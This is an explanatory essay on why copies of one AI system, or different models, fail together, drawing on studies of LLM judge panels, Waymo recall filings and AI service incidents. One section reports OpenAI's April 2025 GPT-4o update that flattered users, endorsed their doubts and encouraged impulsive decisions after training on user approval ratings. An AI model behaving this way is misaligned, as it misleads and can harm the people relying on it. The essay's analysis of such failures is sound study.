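Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel of different models is worth. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the error correlation for all 36 pairs of judges, and entered the average, 0.391, into the effective-number formula:

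9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent judges. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with this correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, fewer than one item would be expected to fool all nine. The judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Changing the wording of the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

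The human standard is open to objection because, where annotators were divided, a judge that chose the minority reading counted as wrong even if that reading was defensible. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which gave 15 models a legal exam of 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

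| Task | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |

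The first four rows come from Kohli, and the last figure for Colombian law follows from the 15 models' individual scores. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and estimating each judge's error rates statistically, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and one with independent errors.

### When every model is wrong

A vote among models, or a router that picks one model for each question, can only return an answer that at least one of the models gave. The share of questions that every model gets wrong therefore limits the accuracy of both methods. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this share β, which is unrelated to the beta factor of reliability engineering.

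Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no system that voted among their answers or routed each problem to one model could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

Chen used the rates at which pairs of models failed together to predict how many of the 330 problems all 67 would fail. In Chen's statistical model, each AI model has a hidden score on every problem and fails when the score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a joint normal distribution. Chen set the thresholds to match each AI model's accuracy and the correlations to match, as closely as possible, how often each pair failed together. The statistical model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, or seven or eight, which is less than half the observed number.

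Pairwise figures can't settle how often a whole panel fails, as a small example adapted from Chen's proof makes clear. Two panels each have three members, A, B and C, and face four questions. The table lists the members that fail:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel X | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Panel Y | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both panels, every member fails on half the questions and every pair fails together on a quarter of them, as independent members would, so the correlation is zero for every pair. Yet on every question at least one member of panel X is right, while all the members of panel Y fail together on one question in four.

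In a large panel, the rate at which all models fail together depends mostly on the problems that no model can solve, even if there are few of them. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of problems, and each fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of problems, and either ten or 67 models on 5.0%. A normal distribution fitted to the pairs doesn't include problems that every model fails, so its predicted rate keeps falling towards zero as the panel grows. Chen's data show the same divergence. A simpler version of the statistical model, with one common correlation, matched the observed rate for pairs, but the observed rate for all 67 models was about 2.5 times the prediction.

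The evidence comes from 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of total failure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and its lower end is not far above the predicted 2.3%. The excess over the prediction is only nine or ten problems, so errors in the answer key for 3% of the set could explain all of it. Chen reports no audit of the MATH-500 key. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their Fermi questions as possible label errors. The grading program could also have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Chen describes MATH-500 as saturated, so a best score of only 83.6% is a reason to suspect the grading.

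In a second test, Chen gave 18 models 63 hard programming problems. All 18 failed the same five problems (7.9%), about 1.7 times the rate that the full pairwise model predicts. Wrong answer keys are an unlikely explanation, because Chen kept only problems whose accepted reference solution passed the grader. But five problems are very few, and the interval for the rate runs from 2.6% to 17.6%.

Question format also affects how often models appear to fail together. When models answered 130 graduate-level science questions with four options each, they never all missed the same one. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, 18 models all failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. Multiple choice hides shared ignorance because some model will usually guess right. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss only about 1 question in 180.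 But a panel of five AI judges graded the written answers, and the number of questions that all 18 models failed ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many judges had to accept an answer.

### What makes models fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the formula for double failures becomes

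P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found that, across 15 models and five datasets, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. The product of the error rates accounted for 9.3 points of this, and the correlation term for 4.0. They also tested probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal values instead of its answer to judge a claim. With probes, the total fell to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The correlation term fell only to 3.7 points.

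This decomposition shows how much correlated errors hurt performance, but not why the errors are correlated. The most likely causes are wrong labels, common ancestry, hard questions and shared training data, and no experiment has separated the effects of all four.

Wrong labels explain some shared errors but not most. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the questions they had flagged, the models' mean error per question changed by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between models even on simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors. They also found a way to prove shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, they used such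 contradictions to show that at least 2–11% of what two models jointly accepted was false. Measured with the answer key, the figure was 8–37%.

Questions that every model misses may be more likely to be faulty. All 15 models failed on five of the Colombian law questions. Manrique and colleagues judged that one of these required a document the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the correct option.

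Common ancestry has a modest effect. In three studies, models from one family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families:

| Study | Error correlation, same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, four mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
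| Gorbett and colleagues, another type | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In Kohli's study, the three pairs of models with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models across families, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. A more accurate second model would therefore usually help more than one from a different company.

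Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest that hard questions explain the shared errors, but difficulty is itself hard to measure. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators as a measure. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060, so disagreement accounts for little of the correlation. Difficulty could still play a larger role, because a question can mislead every model without dividing people. All 15 models in the Fermi experiment, for instance, overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency explained about 17% of the error that runs of one model shared on a question, and the errors of different models still correlated at 0.60–0.69 without it.

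A preference for certain answer letters can also produce shared patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same knowledge. When Ali rotated the answer options, the largest pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, followed the letter of the answer. This pattern also depended on a single small model. Only a marginal excess remained after Ali corrected for this. These models seem to have differed mainly in how much they knew, with few distinct gaps that another model could have filled.

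Shared training data is the hardest cause to test, since none of these studies varied the text the models learned from. Spiro suggests overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not separate them. In the closest thing to a controlled test, Gottschalk and his co-authors trained small image classifiers on separate images, and most of the correlation remained. Training data and difficulty also overlap as explanations, because a question may be hard for every model due to a misconception in the text they all learned from.

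Some shared causes of error lie outside the models. He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that five different reviewers who read the same stale database provide only one source of evidence.

### When a mixed panel is worth having

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the models fail independently, so a lower score doesn't by itself prove that their errors are correlated. For example, if three models fail independently and are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right only 87% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models and found that voting was on average 2 percentage points worse than the best member on easier benchmarks and 10 points worse on a hard one.

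Diversity helps among models of similar quality. Chen tested six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated runs of the best one. At these correlations, three answers from different models are equivalent to 1.6 independent answers, and three from the same model to 1.15. The mixed trio scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than three runs of the best model, and it scored higher in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 the gain was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, although none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of the best model alone.

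A panel also looks better when it is compared with its average member. The 15-model vote on Colombian law beat 11 of its members and was about ten points more accurate than the average one. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of small models did better than single large judges on six datasets, and explains that the study compared panels with the average judge. Someone who doesn't know which model is best, and has no labelled data to find out, can reasonably prefer the vote.

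Even when voting among models isn't useful, their disagreements help identify likely errors. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which it was unanimous and 63.1% of the rest, so a developer could send the disputed items to a person. This catches only some of the errors. In the probe experiments of Gorbett and colleagues, a second model disagreed with about 40% of the more accurate model's false acceptances, whereas it would have disagreed with more than three-quarters if the models' errors had been independent.

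### Layers of protection against unsafe AI

AI developers also rely on diversity when they combine several safety methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure failure rates.

Dung and Mai note that ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail with probability 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always fail together. They then compare seven techniques, including training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, debates between AI systems before a human judge, and direct changes to a model's internal representations. They check each one against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Two examples are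 a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a safety method so costly that developers are unwilling to use it.

Many failure modes seem to be shared, because the conditions that cause them are so broad that they can defeat even methods with nothing technical in common. Other failure modes are narrow. Debate, for example, fails if falsehoods are easier to defend than truths, which doesn't matter for most other methods.

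Techniques can share a failure mode without their failures being highly correlated. Two techniques can both be vulnerable to a jump in capabilities and still fail on different occasions, and the analysis doesn't cover how likely each condition is. Developers also can't simply combine all seven techniques, because although some fit easily into current training methods, one would require training a different kind of system from scratch.

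Even so, the argument supports Dung and Mai's recommendation that researchers often favour safety techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable ones that fail alongside the rest. Suppose an existing safeguard fails once in 100 cases. Adding a second that fails in exactly the same cases doesn't help, but adding one that fails independently, once in 10 cases, cuts the combined failure rate to 1 in 1,000.

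Testing safeguards only in pairs would not be enough to reveal dangerous overlaps. Suppose that ten safeguards each fail in 10% of cases, and that one condition, present in 1 case in 1,000, defeats all ten. Otherwise, they fail independently. The correlation between any two is then only about 0.009, but all ten fail together in at least 1 case in 1,000, which is ten million times the rate expected if all their failures were independent.

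## Records of deployed fleets that share one model

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless taxis on one driving system. Its failures are unusually well documented because US law requires makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Reporting and correcting a defect counts as a recall even if the fix is a software update that doesn't require taking any car to a garage.

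In a recall report to NHTSA, the maker estimates what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. The figure can be low for a mechanical part if only one batch is bad. Waymo put the figure at 100% in both NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones. Yet the second report lists only 13 cases of cars wrongly entering construction zones, in a fleet of 3,871. As the fleet arithmetic predicts, a weakness shared by every car makes cars fail together only when several meet the trigger at once. Cars can also fail together because they depend on the same support system, such as the staff who respond to their requests for help.

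### Two collisions with one truck

On 11 December 2023, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions caused only minor damage.

Waymo said in its February 2024 recall announcement that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup kept pointing in a different direction from the truck towing it. Both cars had this weakness, and the same pickup triggered it in each. No support system was involved. The fault was probably in a learned component, since Waymo's published research uses neural networks to predict how other road users will move, but the company did not say so.

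Waymo began releasing corrected software on 20 December and finished on 12 January. One car's mistake can lead to a correction for the whole fleet, but this correction took at least nine days, and the second car needed it within minutes.

### A blackout and a backlog of questions

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's account of the outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the street for an answer, adding to the congestion.

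A backlog can build quickly even when staff normally have spare capacity. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5, so they have four times the capacity they need. If an outage raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour.

The remote staff were a shared dependency, like the power supply that feeds both pumps in the cooling system. Cars running a completely different network would still have waited if they had sent their questions to the same people, so this failure provides little evidence about the weights. The weakness was a cautious rule Waymo wrote when its fleet was smaller. The company responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark signals with less hesitation.

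### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Cars did this five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, filed a recall with NHTSA on 17 June and finished updating its driverless cars on 29 June.

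The 13 entries fell on three dates. If they had been scattered at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of this would have been less than one in ten billion. Waymo mentioned other events that it did not list, so the full record was probably less clustered, but five entries in one day and seven in another are still strong evidence of shared triggers. But even on the worst day, only about one car in 550 entered a closed lane.

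The new software did not end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the next recall filing that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

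News reports give different dates for the Burlingame entries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives 5 November. The filing's date of 9 November is more credible and fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which was published on 17 November and places the entries in the previous week. The date matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. By the filing's date, the three cars entered the closure three days after the update, rather than one day before it.

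California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. By 17 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the company had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The pause therefore covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles. When cars share a weakness, failures in one place can halt a service in every city at once.

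On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One was for the closed lanes. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Six of the company's recalls show how large a population each weakness covered:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Mispredicted the path of a badly towed vehicle | Software update |
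| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off before a school bus had finished signalling | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Interim remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; software fix still in progress |
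| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

Growth will make joint failures more common even if the software stays as good as it is. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to an October report that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times its current fleet. If all of them drove in the same places, the number of pairs that could meet the same road closure would rise about 25-fold. Expansion into new cities would make the rise smaller.

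### What went wrong inside the cars

The filings describe the cars' behaviour but don't identify which parts of the system are neural networks. For the entries of 18 May, Waymo said that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A failure to recognise cones or signs suggests a fault in learned perception, while a wrong priority could come from learned planning or from rules that engineers wrote. Separate sensing channels like Mobileye's might help a car recognise a closure, but they would not help it weigh the closure against another hazard.

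The Phoenix entries also had an operational side, because the closures were planned in advance and information about them could have reached a car before its cameras detected a sign. Waymo's remedy in June included new software, better identification of planned construction zones, and more help from remote staff.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down but fail to stop.

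Waymo's November recall over closed lanes covers both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. This weakly suggests that the cause lies in software or training the two generations share, rather than in one generation's sensors.

The school-bus fault arose from a combination of existing features and a software change. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and these features had caused no such trouble before. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

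The prediction method may well be learned, and not blocking a bus sounds like a deliberate design rule. A fault tree with one basic event for the predictor and another for the rule would have missed this failure, because the error appeared only when one part acted on the other's output. The rule worked as designed, and the new predictions may have been better on average.

### Low crash rates and common failures

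Potter quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. These figures do not conflict with the recalls, because crash statistics leave out failures that don't cause a crash. None of the closed-lane incidents in the November filing caused a collision, and neither did the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall. Crash statistics also leave out cars that sit at dark traffic lights waiting for an answer.

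Average crash rates can also hide common-mode failures that do cause crashes. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year over the fleet's mileage, and the fleet normally has 5, but once every ten years a hidden fault causes 20 more in one night. The fleet's long-run average is then 7 a year, still 93% below human drivers, and in nine years out of ten the published figure would be 95% below. A passenger choosing a taxi should care about the average, but a city that has to send ambulances also needs to know how many crashes could happen in one night.

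Human drivers are a fair standard for the average, but their failures are not perfectly independent either. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes six vehicles passing one stopped bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. Only one was a Waymo, and it had been the first to stop. The other five drivers had separate brains and training, but they faced the same confusing or tempting situation, as the programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

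### A model that flattered everyone

All copies of a language model can fail together without any unusual trigger. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often favour agreement. The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Unlike the blackout, this was clearly a failure of learned behaviour. That behaviour was stored in the weights, so it was present wherever the new version ran. The trigger was an ordinary conversation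 in which someone wanted approval, which thousands of copies could encounter every minute.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases checked for flattery, and it released the update. The trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' approval, which was close to what the faulty training had optimised.

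On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, which the new weights had spread to all users within two days. The next day it began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours and removed the behaviour.

### Correlated choices

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a 2026 document that describes how the company wants its model to think and behave, lists correlation among the ways Claude's position differs from a human professional's. Every copy of a model generation has the same weights, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and "consistent mistakes compound".

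Suppose one in ten professionals would misjudge a certain kind of request. If a thousand clients each take such a request to a different professional, about a hundred get a bad answer. If they all take it to copies of one model that almost always judges the request the same way, either nearly all get a good answer or nearly all get a bad one. The constitution therefore suggests that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might send a given message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them.

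This advice concerns judgement and doesn't measure how correlated the choices are. It also cannot help with an error the model doesn't recognise, because a copy that considers a thousand users still does so with the same weights as every other copy.

### Claude faults outside the weights

In 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton described all of Claude's servers as identical. A year later, Claude ran on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the software around the weights differed between them. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the model's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, none of them in the weights.

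The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a user who got one bad answer was likely to get more. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

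A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips caused the second fault, which began on 25 August. The software occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The fault did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms.

The third fault began when Anthropic changed the code that selects each piece of text. The change exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's chips. Some steps of the calculation used more digits than others, so they could produce different results for which piece was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely piece. A related method for quickly finding the most likely pieces gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same request could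 succeed at one time and fail at another.

In these cases, copies with the same weights failed at different rates because they ran in different surroundings. Many users avoided the second fault because the fleet used different kinds of chips. This diversity also made diagnosis harder, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A single failure rate for the model would have been an inaccurate description of both the healthy and the faulty servers, because it would have averaged over them.

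### The advantages of identical copies

Sharing one model also has large benefits, and the clearest is pooled experience. In one day, 3,871 cars accumulate as much service as one car does in more than ten years. The first known school-bus failure of the kind covered by Waymo's later recall occurred on 22 September 2025. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses at an increased rate, found the cause and wrote a correction. They installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known failure. If each car had run its own separately trained network, engineers would have learned much less about the other cars from a failure in one, and they would have needed thousands of corrections.

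Waymo owns all its cars, so it can fix a defect without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. It can also bar the whole fleet from a certain kind of road. In privately owned cars, a mechanical defect can stay on the road for years because some owners never respond to a recall.

Rolling back a faulty version works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. OpenAI had such a version, because the flattery came with the new update. Waymo's school-bus fault also first appeared in a particular release, that of 20 August 2025. But the construction-zone recall covers driving systems produced since March 2022, so no earlier release in that period was known to be free of the problem. Waymo's only immediate option was to keep the cars off freeways.

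### Staged release

A developer can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing each new version to a few copies first, and to the rest only if those perform well. While the fleet is mixed, copies with the old version serve as a comparison group, since they meet the same weather and traffic.

Staged release reduces the number of failures that happen after a fault is noticed. If a fault makes each car fail once in 1,000 days and engineers need ten days to understand it, 4,000 cars running the new version will have about 40 more failures in that time, while 200 cars will have about two. A small first stage also caps how many cars can fail at once when a blackout or a closed road triggers the fault. Staged release doesn't much reduce the number of failures it takes to notice a fault. By the rule of three, a trial must be large enough to produce about three independent failures on average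 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, whether 30 copies or 3,000 take part.

A small trial takes longer to reveal a rare fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the school-bus fault, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. Across 3,067 cars, that is about one citation per 13,000 car-days. A trial of 100 cars for four weeks would have had about a 19% chance of producing at least one citation. A 95% chance would have required about 39,000 car-days, or nearly two weeks of driving by the entire fleet. Waymo released the August software gradually and reached broad deployment in mid-September, before the first known failure.

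Citations undercount failures, and simulation can expose a fault before it affects any car. But a trial small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal rare faults. The best trial would include many of the situations that matter, for example by sending the first updated cars past schools during term.

Corrections can also go out in stages, but some copies keep the old fault until the rollout is complete. The school-bus correction took 12 days to reach every car, and at least one of the 12 citations dates from that period.

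### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Correcting every copy at once helps only if the correction works. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025, after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 6 November 2026, it replaced this investigation with a recall query (a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate) covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had installed the correction on all affected cars.

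That sounds like proof that the correction failed, but the periods are very unequal. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks. By the time of the query, roughly 35 school weeks had passed since the correction. If the correction had prevented 70% of incidents per school week, there would still have been more incidents after it than before:

| | School weeks | Incidents per week, relative | Incidents, relative |
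|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| After a 70% reduction | 35 | 0.3 | 10.5 |

The calculation assumes that NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period, and it leaves out the growth of the fleet, which would add to the later total. The correction is still incomplete, because three incidents in ten remain and the law requires cars to stop for a school bus every time.

Some later incidents may also have had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. In the behaviour that Waymo had corrected, the software itself determined that the car was in the way. The software still had a weakness in the Austin incident, because it needed help with flashing red lights and then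 acted on a wrong answer. But the remote worker made the immediate error, as part of the same support system that the blackout overloaded.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. If so, the fleet went about 20 school weeks without a citation, after receiving 12 in about seven weeks the previous autumn. By the rule of three, the citation rate would now be less than a tenth of what it was. This assumes that police and school districts watched as closely as before and that the cars met at least as many buses. A drop like this would also be consistent with the November 2025 correction being incomplete and later updates fixing the remaining problems. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

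The record of corrections is worse for freeways. The seven entries of 18 May came after Waymo's operational changes in April. Eight incidents in October and early November followed the software update that it finished in June, and the three entries at Burlingame followed the update of 6 November. Because the cars ran identical copies of one model, each change was easy to install across the fleet, but the weakness that remained was also in every car.

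### Encounters that nobody has published

These records show that copies of one system do fail together. The causes include one obstacle in the path of two cars, an overloaded team of helpers, a closed road, and an update that changed behaviour everywhere. The records cannot show how often this happens, because almost all of them count failures but not opportunities to fail.

At Burlingame, three Waymo cars entered one closure. If only three passed the site that night, the system failed there every time, and any other copy would probably have failed too. If 300 passed, the system failed 1% of the time, and the other 297 copies handled the same cones correctly. The difficulty function's value for this closure, θ, could therefore be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. Estimating an error correlation would require the number of cars that passed and the number that went wrong at many closures, including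 those where none did.

Incident counts also depend on how closely incidents are monitored. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the district could document 19 violations by Waymo cars. Cameras don't cover every set of traffic cones. The counts differ even for school buses. Waymo linked 12 citations to its recalled fault, while NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin and, as Bot Mutiny notes, marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

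Unlike the other records, Anthropic's report gives failures as a share of all requests, because servers log each request whether or not it fails. Waymo evidently has similar data, since its engineers found the school-bus fault by analysing an increased rate of violations, and calculating a rate requires a count of either buses encountered or miles driven.
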